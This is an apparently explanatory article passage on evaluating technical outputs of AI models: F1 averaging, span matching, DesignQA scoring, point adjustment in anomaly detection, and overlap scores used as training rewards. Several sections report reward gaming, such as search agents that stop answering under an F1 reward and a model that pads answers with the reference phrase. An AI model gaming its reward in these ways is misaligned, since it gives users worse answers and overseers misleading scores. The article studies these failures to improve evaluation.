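The model confuses some lubrication and electrical faults with each other. It also misses 18 cracks, and labels 10 of them as lubrication faults and 8 as electrical faults.

- Micro-averaging adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all classes before calculating F1. The result is 0.95.
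- Weighted averaging takes the mean of the three F1 scores in proportion to the number of records in each class. The result is 0.94.
- Macro-averaging takes the plain mean of the three scores. The result is 0.70.

The first two averages barely reflect the model's failure on cracks. If the model had missed all 20, the micro-average would have fallen only from 0.947 to 0.945. When every record gets exactly one label, micro-averaged F1 equals accuracy, because each wrong label is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another. It therefore loses F1's advantage over accuracy.

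Macro-averaging exposes the failure here because there are only three classes. With 30 classes, a model that scores 0.95 on 29 of them and 0 on the last still has a macro-average of 0.92. If one fault type matters more than the others, the evaluator has to report its recall separately.

### Strict and partial matching of extracted text

When a model extracts items from a document, the evaluator must first decide what counts as the same item. Suppose an inspection report mentions a "hairline crack in number 2 bearing housing". The reference lists the part as "number 2 bearing housing", and the model extracts "bearing housing".

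Under strict matching, the two spans must start and end at the same words. If they don't, the model's answer counts as two errors, a false positive for the span it gave and a false negative for the correct span. If the report contains ten parts and the model gets the other nine exactly right, F1 is 0.90. If the model had omitted this part, F1 would have been 0.95, so strict matching can give a model a higher score for omitting an item than for getting it nearly right.

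Partial matching gives credit for overlap, so F1 is 0.95 if an incomplete span earns half a point and 1.00 if any overlap counts as a match. But the missing words were "number 2", and a fitter with only the extracted list wouldn't know which housing to open. Partial matching would also give credit for extracting "crack" from "no crack". Strict matching, however, penalises a harmless extra "the" as heavily as a missing part number. A large gap between the strict and partial scores is a reason to read the boundary errors.

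### Component names in DesignQA

DesignQA, the race-car benchmark, uses very lenient partial matching for its 31 questions about component names. The model is given a drawing with one part highlighted and has to name it. Doris and colleagues didn't want to penalise small spelling errors, so they calculated F1 over characters instead of words. They compared each answer with a list of accepted synonyms and kept the highest score. If the correct answer is "front hoop", "front hoope" scores higher than "front motor", whereas token F1 would score them equally.

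Character F1 ignores letter order, and most English names share many letters. As a baseline, the team answered each question with two consecutive words picked at random from the rulebook. These answers scored 0.36 on average. GPT-4o, given the whole rulebook, scored 0.54, which is only 28% of the way from the baseline to a perfect score.

When the highlighted part was the steering wheel, the steering column or the steering rack, GPT-4o answered "impact attenuator" twice and "front hoop" once. An impact attenuator absorbs energy in a crash and has nothing to do with steering. But "impact attenuator" has 16 letters, "steering column" has 14, and they share nine, so this answer would score 2 × 9/(16 + 14), or 0.60, for the steering column, which is above GPT-4o's average for the whole set. The same answer would score 0.50 for the steering rack and 0.34 for the steering wheel.

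The same caution applies to newer results. The best system in *MCERF*'s main comparison scored 0.64 on these questions, and GPT-5-mini scored 0.60 without seeing the rulebook. Neither score gives the share of parts the model named correctly, which is what an engineer would want to know.

### Lists of rules

Another 30 DesignQA questions ask for the numbers of all the rules relevant to a term such as "suspension". Here F1 compares the answer's list of rule numbers with the correct list. Ten rules picked at random scored 0.14, GPT-4o with the whole rulebook scored 0.42, and *MCERF*'s best systems reached 0.56.

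Much of GPT-4o's loss came from omissions. For "aerodynamic", it left out three rules that contain the word and three more that such rules refer to. F1 treats all omissions alike, so if ten rules apply and the model lists only nine of them, F1 is 0.95 whether the missing rule concerns the position of a sticker or the strength of the brakes. Omissions are also more harmful than extra rules, because an engineer can dismiss an irrelevant rule after reading it, but a team that never sees a relevant one may build a car that fails inspection. Recall is therefore more informative than F1 for this task, preferably with more weight on the rules that affect safety.

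Strict matching also causes trouble because the rules are nested. In one of *MCERF*'s examples, the reference contained rule F.11.2.1, and the model listed its sub-rules F.11.2.1.a, b and c instead. Strict matching counts this as three false positives and one false negative, although an engineer who looked up the sub-rules would be in the right place. Formatting also lowered Claude 3 Opus's score, because it began its lists with an introductory phrase and sometimes separated the numbers with spaces instead of commas.

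The averaging method also affects these results. DesignQA macro-averages over questions, so a question with two relevant rules counts as much as one with 40. If a model finds both rules for the first question and 10 of the 40 for the second, with no false positives, its F1 scores are 1.00 and 0.40, which average 0.70. If the rules from both questions are pooled, the model has found 12 of 42, for an F1 of 0.44.

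### Point adjustment: why random alarms score well

A scoring rule can distort F1 far more than any of these choices. The best-documented case comes from anomaly detection in industrial sensor data. The detector marks each time step as normal or anomalous, and a fault usually lasts many steps. An operator may need only one alarm per fault, so in 2018 researchers introduced point adjustment, which counts every step of a fault as detected if the detector flags any of them.

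*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives a small example in which adjustment raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 on the same predictions.

This adjustment rewards guessing. Suppose a recording has 10,000 time steps and contains ten faults of 100 steps each, and a program flags 3% of all steps at random. It flags about 30 of the 1,000 faulty steps and raises about 270 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.05. But each fault has a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one flag, and the adjustment then counts all 100 of its steps as detected. This raises the number of detected faulty steps to about 950 without adding false alarms, so the F1 rises to 0.86.

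It is reasonable to treat one alarm as enough, but the adjusted score mixes two units by counting a single lucky flag as 100 correct steps and a single false alarm as one wrong step. If we counted whole faults and separate alarms instead, the program would have found nine or ten faults and raised about 260 false alarms, too many for any plant to install it.

Most studies of time-series anomaly detection had computed F1 under a protocol called point adjustment, and their high scores gave the impression of clear progress. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed, in theory and by experiment, that random anomaly scores can easily match the best published methods under this protocol.

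The distortion also changes which detector appears best. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Causality Help in Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection?*, compared their detector with random scores on telemetry from a NASA Mars mission. F1 was 0.87 for the random scores and 0.86 for the detector with adjustment, but 0.20 and 0.35 without it. The inflation also varies between datasets, so a reader can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. In *COMET* (2026), removing the adjustment lowered one detector's F1 from 0.93 to 0.46 on server data, but only from 0.85 to 0.77 on the water treatment data.

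### What replaced it

Later protocols keep some of the tolerance but make it harder to score hits by luck. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a survey of these measures, describes several. The table applies them to the random program from the worked example.

| Protocol | Requirement for credit | F1 of random alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | each faulty step counts separately | 0.05 |
| Point adjustment | one flag anywhere in the fault | 0.86 |
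| Delay limit | one flag in the first 5 steps | 0.20 |
| PA%K, with K at 20 | flags on at least 20% of the fault | 0.05 |
| Composite F-score | one flag anywhere for recall, but precision over unadjusted steps | 0.18 |

The survey recommends the composite score when one warning during the fault is enough. A delay limit suits a plant where a late warning is useless.

Other replacements give credit for flags close to a fault. Affiliation F1 depends on the distance in time between predictions and real anomalies. VUS-ROC and VUS-PR widen each anomaly by a range of margins and average the results over all alarm thresholds. VUS-ROC measures the trade-off between detections and the false-alarm rate, while VUS-PR uses precision and recall.

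In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested these replacements with detectors that had no skill. In the main test, on 250 recordings, a single random attempt rarely came within 10% of the best of six real detectors. Lyu then kept the best of several random attempts, as a researcher might run a model repeatedly and report only the best run. With 41 attempts, the best one reached that level on 98% of the recordings under affiliation F1 and 60% under VUS-ROC, but only 8% under VUS-PR. Random flags have an average precision equal to the share of anomalous steps, typically 0.34% in these recordings, so extra attempts raise the score little under a measure based on precision. Lyu recommends precision-based measures and asks researchers to disclose how many runs they made.

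Recent work with language models has largely moved away from point adjustment. *LEARN-TS* (2026) reports precision-recall, range-based and affiliation scores. *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) divides the data into separate windows and counts a window as anomalous if any step in it is. This method also tolerates imprecise timing, but it counts both hits and false alarms as whole windows, so one lucky flag can't outweigh many false ones.

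Other papers still use the old protocol, usually alongside stricter scores. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) reports adjusted F1 with two delay-limited variants, and *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) reports it with unadjusted F1 and a PA%K score. *GT-PSSM* (2026) reports both adjusted and unadjusted F1 but treats the unadjusted score as primary, and *AdaTrendLike* (2026) rejects adjustment entirely.

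Even an unadjusted F1 may overstate a detector's performance. *GT-PSSM* and *COMET* use the alarm threshold that gives the best F1, a common practice that requires the correct labels for the test data. Hermary and colleagues avoid maximising F1 directly but acknowledge that their threshold also depends on those labels. Plant operators have to set the threshold before they know which alarms are real, so their detector will usually score lower than the published F1.

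## Using the scores to select or train models

Once a team uses a score to choose a model, fine-tune it towards the reference answers or reward its answers during training, errors in the score affect the answers users receive. Selection and training favour whatever raises the score, including changes that don't make the answers more useful.

Suppose a team builds training data by generating 12 answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest BLEU score. If BLEU and accuracy both followed bell curves with a correlation of ρ, the chosen answer's BLEU score would on average be 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, but its accuracy would be only 1.63ρ standard deviations above. With ρ at 0.22, as Nainia and colleagues found for answers about plants, accuracy would rise by only 0.36 standard deviations, because the team would mostly be selecting for wording similar to the reference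 answer's.

In this simple model, choosing by BLEU still helps a little, but it can do harm if higher scores no longer go with better quality among the highest-scoring answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) tested this by generating up to 2,048 summaries of a text and keeping the one with the best score. Choosing by ROUGE gave clearly worse summaries than choosing by a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which answer people prefer. Quality also began to fall at a much smaller number of candidates with ROUGE than with the reward model.

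### Choosing a model by overlap

*Leveraging Language Models to Discover Evidence-Based Actions for OSS Sustainability* used overlap scores to choose a model and a prompt for extracting practical recommendations from 829 research papers. The two researchers first compared four open models, with three prompts each, on ten papers they had annotated by hand. Six of these papers contained a total of 42 recommendations, each with a single reference phrasing. The table shows five of the 12 combinations.

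| Model and prompt | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, step-by-step instructions | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| MistralLite, cycles of reasoning and action | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral, task description only | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Mixtral, cycles of reasoning and action | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 8B, step-by-step instructions | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.46 |

Mixtral with step-by-step instructions came first on every score by a wide margin. That is a reasonable basis for trying this combination first, and the researchers claim little more, calling the comparison "a pragmatic model-selection heuristic". The scores don't establish that this combination finds better recommendations than the others. Even second place depends on the score used, since MistralLite came second on BLEU while Mixtral with the plain task description came second on ROUGE-L and BERTScore.

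Differences in layout may also explain much of the gap. Mixtral's BLEU score fell from 0.66 to 0.14 when the prompt changed from step-by-step instructions to cycles of reasoning and action, although both prompts asked for the same work, including a confidence score and a short explanation for each recommendation. The second prompt may have produced worse recommendations, or similar ones surrounded by more text, and the scores can't show which.

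The researchers later had two people check 100 of the extracted recommendations, judging whether each was coherent, was precise, and came with a stated effect or evidence. Their final labels matched the model's in 87% to 98% of cases, depending on the question. This is better evidence of quality than the overlap scores, but all 100 recommendations came from the winning combination, so the check can't show that the other 11 would have done worse. It also doesn't cover recommendations that the model missed, and the model extracted nothing from 355 of the 829 papers. To justify the choice, the checkers would have had to rate output from the top few combinations without knowing which combination produced it.

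### Fine-tuning towards the reference format

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on example answers. In an appendix, *MCERF* reports fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 2% of the rules in the Formula SAE rulebook. Each example paired a request for the text of a numbered rule with that text alone as the answer. On DesignQA's verbatim questions, the model's token F1 rose from 0.61 to 0.86, close to the 0.88 that GPT-4o scored with the whole rulebook in its prompt. GPT-5-mini scored 0.93 in the same system without fine-tuning.

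The team credits the improvement to learned formatting and structure. This is plausible because so few examples can teach a layout but not the content of the other 98% of the rules. Even if the test included the training examples, they would have raised the average by less than 0.01. The team also didn't fine-tune its page-search model, so GPT-4o probably received the same pages before and after training.

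*MCERF*'s failure analysis shows how a correct quotation can lose credit. Some models repeated the rule number or added the text of sub-rules, and in a few cases they couldn't find the rule at all. Rule V.1.2 reads "The vehicle must have a minimum wheelbase of 1525 mm", which has eight words after SQuAD's normalisation. If a model quotes it perfectly but first writes "Here is the text of rule V.1.2 verbatim", precision drops to 8/15 and F1 to 0.70.

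Two different changes could therefore produce the same rise in the average. Suppose every answer were either a perfect quotation, scoring 1, or the wrong rule, scoring 0.08 like a rule picked at random. An average of 0.61 would then mean that the model found the right rule 58% of the time, and 0.86 would mean 85%. But the model might also have found the right rule 85% of the time from the start. Its original average would still be 0.61 if its correct quotations scored about 0.70 each, as the wheelbase rule does when quoted with the short introduction.

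To separate the two, an evaluator could compare each answer with every rule in the book and count how often the closest match is the rule requested. The evaluator could also remove rule numbers and introductions from the original model's answers and score them again to see how much of the gap came from formatting. A third test would be to change 1525 to 1535 on the page supplied to the model and see which number it gives. If the fine-tuned model beat the original on these tests, and on a rulebook with a different layout, it would have become better at finding and reading rules.

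Learning the format is still useful here, because the answer should be only the text of the rule. But *MCERF* also suggests that fine-tuning on human-written explanations might improve a model's explanations of compliance. Such fine-tuning would very likely raise BLEU and ROUGE-L, whether or not the reasoning improved. The paper is inconsistent about its benefits, since its conclusions list fine-tuning among the additions that brought no significant improvement.

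### What an overlap reward teaches

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question and a program gives each one a reward. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. In a simple version, training weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average.

Suppose the reference is "25 Nm", the reward is token F1 and the model writes four answers:

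| Answer | Correct? | F1 reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 Nm | no | 0.50 | +0.275 |
| 25 newton metres | yes | 0.40 | +0.175 |
| 0.025 kNm | yes | 0 | −0.225 |
| not stated | no | 0 | −0.225 |

Training on these scores would encourage the wrong torque most strongly and discourage a correct answer in kilonewton metres as much as no answer. The four scores would mislead an evaluator who used them only to describe the model, but training on them would also make the model more likely to write "52 Nm".

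Token F1 also rewards hedging. Suppose the reference is "25" and a model gives 25 and 52 equal probability. Picking one at random scores 0.50 on average. Writing "25 52" always scores 0.67, because recall is 1 and precision is 1/2, whereas exact match would score it 0.

Developers use F1 despite this because partial credit makes training easier. If all the answers to a question get the same reward, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, warns that a reward based only on correctness is nearly binary and makes training prone to collapse. It recommends F1 as a partial fix, alongside several others, and cautions that agents will try to exploit richer rewards too.

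### The earlier experience with ROUGE

Summarisation researchers ran into these problems years before current language models. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) trained a model on news articles in three ways: imitating human summaries, reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward, and a mixture of the two. Five people then rated each version's summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing which version had produced them.

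| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 35.5 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 39.1 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 36.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the ROUGE-L reward alone produced the highest ROUGE-L score and the worst summaries. One source article was about the racing driver Jenson Button, who failed to start a race in Bahrain. The ROUGE-trained model's summary says Button "has out-qualified" and finished ahead of Nico Rosberg, but the article says this about another driver. The summary also ends in fragments such as "And." It still had a higher ROUGE score than the other two models' summaries. Training on a mixture of imitation and the reward worked better, probably because imitation kept the sentences readable while the reward improved the choice of content.

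*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) argues that ROUGE's faults probably grow when it is used as both the reward and the evaluation. A rise in ROUGE after training on ROUGE shows that the training worked, but not that the summaries improved. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) found that ROUGE could hardly identify which of 2,500 summaries people liked. The team instead trained a reward on human ratings, and the resulting summaries were rated significantly higher than those of the best systems at the time.

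### Search agents that stopped answering

Token F1 became a common reward for AI agents that search for information and then give a short answer. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, compared it with exact match by training the open model Qwen2.5-7B with each reward and testing it on seven sets of general-knowledge questions. They also tried F1 with two small penalties:

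$$R = F_1 - 0.1\,[\text{no search}] - 0.1\,[\text{no answer}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the agent left out that step and 0 otherwise.

| Training reward | Average exact match | Average token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 |
| Token F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 |

The agent trained on F1 did worse than the one trained on exact match, even when both were scored by F1. Xu and colleagues found that its score dropped sharply during training because it answered far fewer questions. It was about as accurate as before on those it did answer. The researchers attribute the missing answers to the reward, which is zero for both a wrong answer and no answer, and so does not discourage the agent from leaving questions unanswered.

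That can't be the whole explanation. Exact match also gives zero in both cases, and it gives less partial credit for a near miss, so an agent trained on it has even less reason to attempt an answer. Under either reward, an attempt has some chance of scoring higher than giving no answer. The collapse therefore probably depended on the details of training as well as on the reward. The penalties did prevent it, and they also helped the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, whose average exact match rose from 0.288 to 0.321.

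*R1-Searcher* (2025) found instead that F1 worked better than exact match as a reward. Its training also rewarded using the required format, which, like the penalties, may have kept the agent answering. The team also tried a more lenient reward that gave full credit if the reference appeared anywhere in the answer. The model learned to write long answers that contained the right phrase among irrelevant information.

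With the penalties, a completely wrong answer earns 0 and no answer earns −0.1, so the agent should always guess. This is a drawback in technical work, where a maintenance engineer would rather hear that the manual gives no torque value than receive an invented one. *Learning When Not to Answer* (Godin, Kumar and Mittal, 2019) proposes a three-level reward in which a correct answer earns the most, no answer earns less, and a wrong answer earns the least.

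Suppose a correct answer earns 1, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −*c*. Answering then pays only if the probability *p* of being right satisfies

$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With *c* at 4, the agent should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. This works only if the program marks correct answers as correct. If it scored "0.025 kNm" as wrong, the agent would learn to withhold correct answers.

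### Replacing F1 with a judge

Wan and colleagues, who catalogued F1's scoring errors, first trained their search agent using F1 as the reward. They then replaced F1 with a cheap LLM judge that used the reference answer to mark each response right or wrong. The agent improved substantially faster with the judge.

The team also changed the training algorithm, cleaned and selected the training questions, and let the agent recover from errors such as a badly formatted search request. Together with the new reward, these changes raised the average share of correct answers from 61.4% to 71.1%. Error recovery accounts for 1.2 points of the gain. The 9.7-point gain therefore doesn't measure the judge's contribution, and the paper shows the effect of the new reward alone only as a curve.

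The comparison may also favour the agent trained with the judge, because a larger model from the same family, Google's Gemini 2.5, graded the final test and gave verdicts much like those used in training. The two judges agreed on 97.6% of 1,176 answers. The team examined the 28 disagreements and found the smaller judge wrong in 15 and the larger one wrong in 13. The team's spot check of the larger judge makes it unlikely that the gain came from mistakes the two judges shared, but long engineering explanations would be harder to judge.

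Changing the reward also doesn't fix a bad reference answer, and any reward that compares answers with a faulty reference can teach the model a mistake. When another language model checked the training questions, it rejected 62% of the original set and 39% of a harder set added later, for faults such as ambiguous wording and incorrect or incomplete references.

*SAAS* (2026), which trains agents to avoid unnecessary searches, still uses F1 as its accuracy reward. It counts an answer as fully correct only if its F1 is 1, so a correct answer in different units than the reference answer would not qualify.

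### When BLEU worked as a reward

The best evidence for an overlap reward comes from *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The paper first tested how often BLEU agreed with people's choices between two chatbots' answers to the same request. With five reference answers written by strong language models, BLEU picked the preferred answer 74.2% of the time. A large reward model picked it 75.6% or 77.6% of the time (the paper gives both figures), and always picking the longer answer matched people's choices 65.1% of the time.

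The team then trained three open models with BLEU as the reward, using 5,000 requests on which the untrained model had scored low. An LLM judge graded the results on four tests of general instruction following. The table gives the averages for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.3 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 |
| Reward model | 45.9 |
| Imitating the references for the same number of steps | 45.8 |

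The BLEU reward did almost as well as the reward model, and a BLEU score can be up to 48 times faster to compute. Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written each answer. They judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. In an automatic check of factual claims, the BLEU-trained model also scored higher than the other on two of three question sets and about the same on the third. These results contradict any general claim that training on BLEU ruins a model.

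The results depended heavily on the references, however. In smaller runs with 1,000 requests, the average score was 45.3 with the dataset's own references and 34.6 with references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was hardly better than no training. This is probably because Gemini's references were far longer than the answers in the team's first test. Training the model to imitate the references worked about as well as using BLEU as the reward, which suggests that much of the benefit came from having good answers to learn from.

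BLEU also had an easier task here than it would have with technical answers. Most of the training requests involved writing, and an untrained model often ignores such requests. In one example from the paper, it answered a request for headlines with computer code and some Korean text. BLEU easily separates such an answer from a relevant one. BLEU scores matched people's judgments poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because equivalent expressions can look so different, and Chang and colleagues list this as a limitation. BLEU did better on code, but it was compared with users' preferences, not with whether the code worked. In FVEval, the model with the highest BLEU score was far less accurate than GPT-4o.

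The training method compares attempts at the same request and rescales their rewards, so even a small difference in BLEU can have a large effect. Real attempts at the bolt instruction differ in wording as well as torque, so one with the wrong torque can score higher than a correct one. "Tighten the M8 flange bolts to 52 Nm in a cross pattern" has a BLEU score of 0.73, while the correct "Torque the M8 flange bolts to 25 Nm, working crosswise" has 0.52. If these were the only two attempts, training would make the wrong torque more likely. If all the attempts were identical except for the torque, the correct ones would score highest and the model would learn the right value.

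## Choosing a better measure for the task

The right measure for a technical output depends on who will act on it and what a mistake in it would do.

### A procedure

1. Name the decision that the output serves. For example, a fitter will tighten bolts to the stated torque, or a buyer will order the cables in a schedule.
2. List the errors that would spoil that decision, with help from somebody who does the work. Mark those that make the output unusable however good the rest of it is.
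3. For each error, take the most direct check available. Running or simulating the output is the most direct. Comparing its values with known correct ones comes next, then comparing its statements with a reference answer, and then asking a person or a language model for an opinion.
4. Report the marked errors separately, so that a good average can't hide them.

Suppose a model writes instructions for assembling flanges. It may give the wrong torque or tightening pattern, or omit the warning to release the pressure first. A program can read the torque, convert the unit and compare the result with the correct value. Two yes/no questions can cover the pattern and the warning. Instructions with the wrong torque or no warning fail, even if everything else is correct.

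| Output | Suitable measure | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number or short answer | value comparison with units and a tolerance | errors elsewhere in the answer |
| Formula | algebraic equivalence | a correct answer under another convention |
| Text to quote word for word | exact match, after removing any introduction | nothing, if the reference is right |
| Label or list | recall for each important class, or total cost | the seriousness of errors within a class |
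| Program or circuit | tests, simulation or formal equivalence | cases that nobody tested or specified |
| 3D part | validity, fit with other parts, then overall shape | strength, cost, ease of manufacture |
| Engineering design | simulation and design-code checks | requirements that nobody encoded |
| Explanation or diagnosis | claim-level comparison | conditions lost when splitting the text |
| Report or memo | rubric written by engineers | errors that the rubric's writers didn't expect |
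| Advice with many good answers | expert rating, or an LLM judge tested against experts | errors outside the raters' knowledge |

All of these measures depend on good questions and references. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to find out why strong models did badly on six physics tests. One grading program compared formulas by how many edits would turn one into the other. It gave 0 to a model's answer of P/(3√6) for a rope's tension when the reference was √6P/18, although the two are equal. On the three tests drawn from public sources, the physicists traced 148 of 152 apparent failures to the grader, the question or the reference, and only four to the model.

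Faulty questions and reference solutions can affect scores as much as the grader. On a test of condensed matter theory, the physicists corrected the question or reference solution for 29 of the 50 problems and discarded one. With the same grading method, GPT-5.6-Sol's average rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. For four of the six tests, however, the physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt had been marked wrong, so they couldn't find wrong answers that the graders had accepted.

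### Simulation and design-code checks

A design can sound convincing and still break a physical limit. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), which tests AI agents on electricity grid studies, therefore scores the state of the grid after the agent's chosen action. If an agent proposes a way to relieve an overloaded line, a program recalculates the grid with that change and checks for remaining violations. The agent can't see the scoring program or its answers, which makes it harder to tailor a solution to the test.

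*Physical-Engineering's Last Exam* (*PLE*; Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), Google's test for engineering agents, applies the same idea to whole projects. It has 85 tasks in electrical, mechanical, civil and structural engineering. An agent receives a project folder with an average of 61 files, including outdated drawings, and has to produce the schedules, calculations or drawings that a client would pay for. For 41 tasks, a program checks the result against limits taken from design codes, physics and the project documents.

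Most of these tasks have a score with two parts:

$$s = 0.4\,p + 0.6\,G\,O'$$

Here *p* is the share of all constraints that the design meets. *G* is 1 if it meets every hard constraint, meaning those on safety and feasibility, and 0 otherwise. *O′* measures how good the design is, usually by its cost. The program divides a lower bound on the cost of any compliant design by the cost of the agent's design to get *O*, and then compares this with a naive design that complies but that nobody has optimised:

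$$O' = \frac{O - O_{\text{naive}}}{1 - O_{\text{naive}}}$$

with values below 0 raised to 0. Suppose the lower bound for a set of cables is $80,000, the naive design costs $120,000 and the agent's costs $100,000. *O* is 0.80, *O*_naive is 0.67, and *O′* is 0.40. The table shows the score for this and two other designs, with 30 constraints.

| Design | Constraints met | *G* | *O′* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
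| Agent's design at $100,000 | 30 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Naive design at $120,000 | 30 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Cheap design with one cable too thin for its current | 29 | 0 | any | 0.39 |

The gate stops the agent from getting credit for savings that make the design unsafe. But the unsafe design scores almost the same as the naive one, which an electrician could install. Anyone deciding whether to use an agent's designs needs to know what share of them pass the gate, as well as the average score.

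Han and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score, 50.6%. On the program-checked tasks, its outputs met 91% of their constraints on average, but only 41.3% of the outputs met every hard constraint. Four of the tasks have their own, stricter scores. In one, the agent routes cable trays, pipes and sprinklers above 128 equipment cabinets, and one hard clash or unserved row of cabinets reduces the score to 0.

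Such tests are expensive. Google's data supplier paid engineers an average of $4,663 for each task they wrote and $3,157 for each one they checked and made harder. An attempt by the top-scoring agent cost about $17 and took about an hour, so running all 85 tasks three times costs about $4,400. The repeats are necessary because the score on a single task varied by an average of 15 points over three attempts. Rogge (2026) ran six open models on the same test and notes in *Evaluating agents on the Hub* that each task needs its own software container, and that grading may need another container plus an LLM judge.

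A small team can use the same method at much lower cost. A spreadsheet that recalculates the voltage drop for every cable in a model's schedule is already a design-code check. Like Google's check, it can only find violations of rules that somebody has entered.

### Geometry and fit

Overall shape similarity is the counterpart of an overlap score for three-dimensional parts. *CAD-bench*, which runs a model's design code and tests the resulting parts, warns that similarity can miss exact dimensions, the surfaces where parts meet, and whether an assembly works. Its tasks include screw threads that must fit each other and gear trains that must turn.

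CADGenBench's *Metrics* page describes one way of combining similarity with fit. The program first checks that the part is a valid, closed solid, and gives 0 if it isn't. It then calculates

$$\text{score} = 0.4 \times \text{shape} + 0.4 \times \text{interface} + 0.2 \times \text{topology}$$

- Shape compares the volumes and surfaces of the part and the reference.
- Interface tests whether the holes, slots and other mating features would fit the same fixture. Features that must fit together form a group, and the group's score is that of its worst feature.
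- Topology compares the number of separate pieces, through-holes and internal voids.

Suppose the reference is a steel plate measuring 200 × 100 × 10 mm with four 9 mm bolt holes, and a model puts one hole 10 mm from where it should be. The two plates share more than 99% of their combined volume, so shape is about 0.99. Topology is 1 because the number of holes is right. Interface is 0 because the misplaced hole determines the score of the whole group. The total of 0.60 is far below the 0.99 for shape alone, but still high for a plate that can't be bolted on. As with the cables, the part of the score that shows whether the output is usable should have its own column.

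CADGenBench also has editing tasks, in which the model must make a small change to an existing part. A model that returned the part unchanged would get a high similarity score. The benchmark therefore rescales the shape score so that an unchanged part earns 0 and a perfect edit earns 1. It also raises the weight of the shape score to 0.6, so an unchanged part can score at most 0.4 in total.

Text editing needs the same correction. If a model has to change 52 Nm to 25 Nm in the bolt instruction and returns the text unchanged, its token F1 is 0.90. An evaluator should always calculate the score of the unedited text and judge the model by how much it improves on that score.

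### Why embedding similarity doesn't solve the problem

Embedding similarity can score explanations and reports, which can't be simulated. Unlike word counting, it gives credit for synonyms, but it can miss a wrong number. The network that produces the embeddings learns largely from the contexts in which words occur, and "25" and "52" occur in the same contexts. Their embeddings are even more alike in the bolt instruction, where they also have the same neighbouring words.

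As a simplified example, suppose that 11 of the instruction's 12 words match the reference almost perfectly and that the wrong torque, "52", has a similarity of 0.80 to the correct "25". The average is 11.8/12, or about 0.98. If a correct paraphrase averages 0.85 because every word differs a little, any pass mark that accepts the paraphrase will also accept the wrong torque.

Comparing whole-sentence embeddings has the same weakness, because the torque value is a small part of the sentence's meaning. Fine-tuning the embedding model on sentence pairs that differ only in a value might help, but comparing the numbers directly is simpler and more reliable.

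Embedding similarity is still useful for tasks that depend on topic. It can flag answers unrelated to the question, or find the sentence about the torque in a long answer so that another program can check the value.

### Claim-level comparison

Claim-level comparison breaks both texts into statements that can each be true or false. Suppose a telecom engineer asks why calls drop when drivers pass from one mobile cell to the next. The reference answer is:

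"The phone switches to the new cell too late. The time-to-trigger, which is how long the new cell's signal must stay stronger before the phone reports it, is 640 ms. I recommend reducing it to 160 ms and not raising the transmit power."

A model answers: "The handover comes too late because the time-to-trigger is 0.64 s. Cut it to 16 ms and restart the base station."

A language model splits the reference and the answer into claims. For each claim in the reference, it checks whether the answer supports it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. It then compares each claim in the answer with the reference in the same way.

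| Reference | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the phone switches too late | the handover comes too late | match |
| time-to-trigger is 640 ms | time-to-trigger is 0.64 s | match |
| reduce it to 160 ms | cut it to 16 ms | contradiction |
| don't raise the transmit power | – | missing |
| – | restart the base station | unsupported |

Two of the answer's four claims match, and so do two of the reference's four, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50. The list of results is more useful than the F1 because it shows that the diagnosis is right and the remedy is wrong. A setting as short as 16 ms could make phones jump back and forth between cells. An engineer might fail any answer that contradicts the reference on a setting, but allow an omission.

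The method has its own flaws. If the reference says to use 160 ms only on cells beside the motorway, a careless split produces the claim "use 160 ms" without the condition. The score also depends on how finely the program divides the text, since one sentence can become one claim or three. An "unsupported" claim may be correct advice that the reference's author left out, so someone has to review such claims before counting them as errors. The model that does the matching may also fail to match 0.64 s with 640 ms, so it is better to compare numbers with a program.

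Some evidence suggests that models do this narrow task better than they assign overall marks. *DTScribe* (2026), which generates reports about digital twins (computer models of physical systems), suggests this may explain its own results with an LLM judge. The matching may not need a large model. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that a small program that checks whether statements follow from a source text found errors as well as an LLM judge did.

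### Rubrics written by engineers

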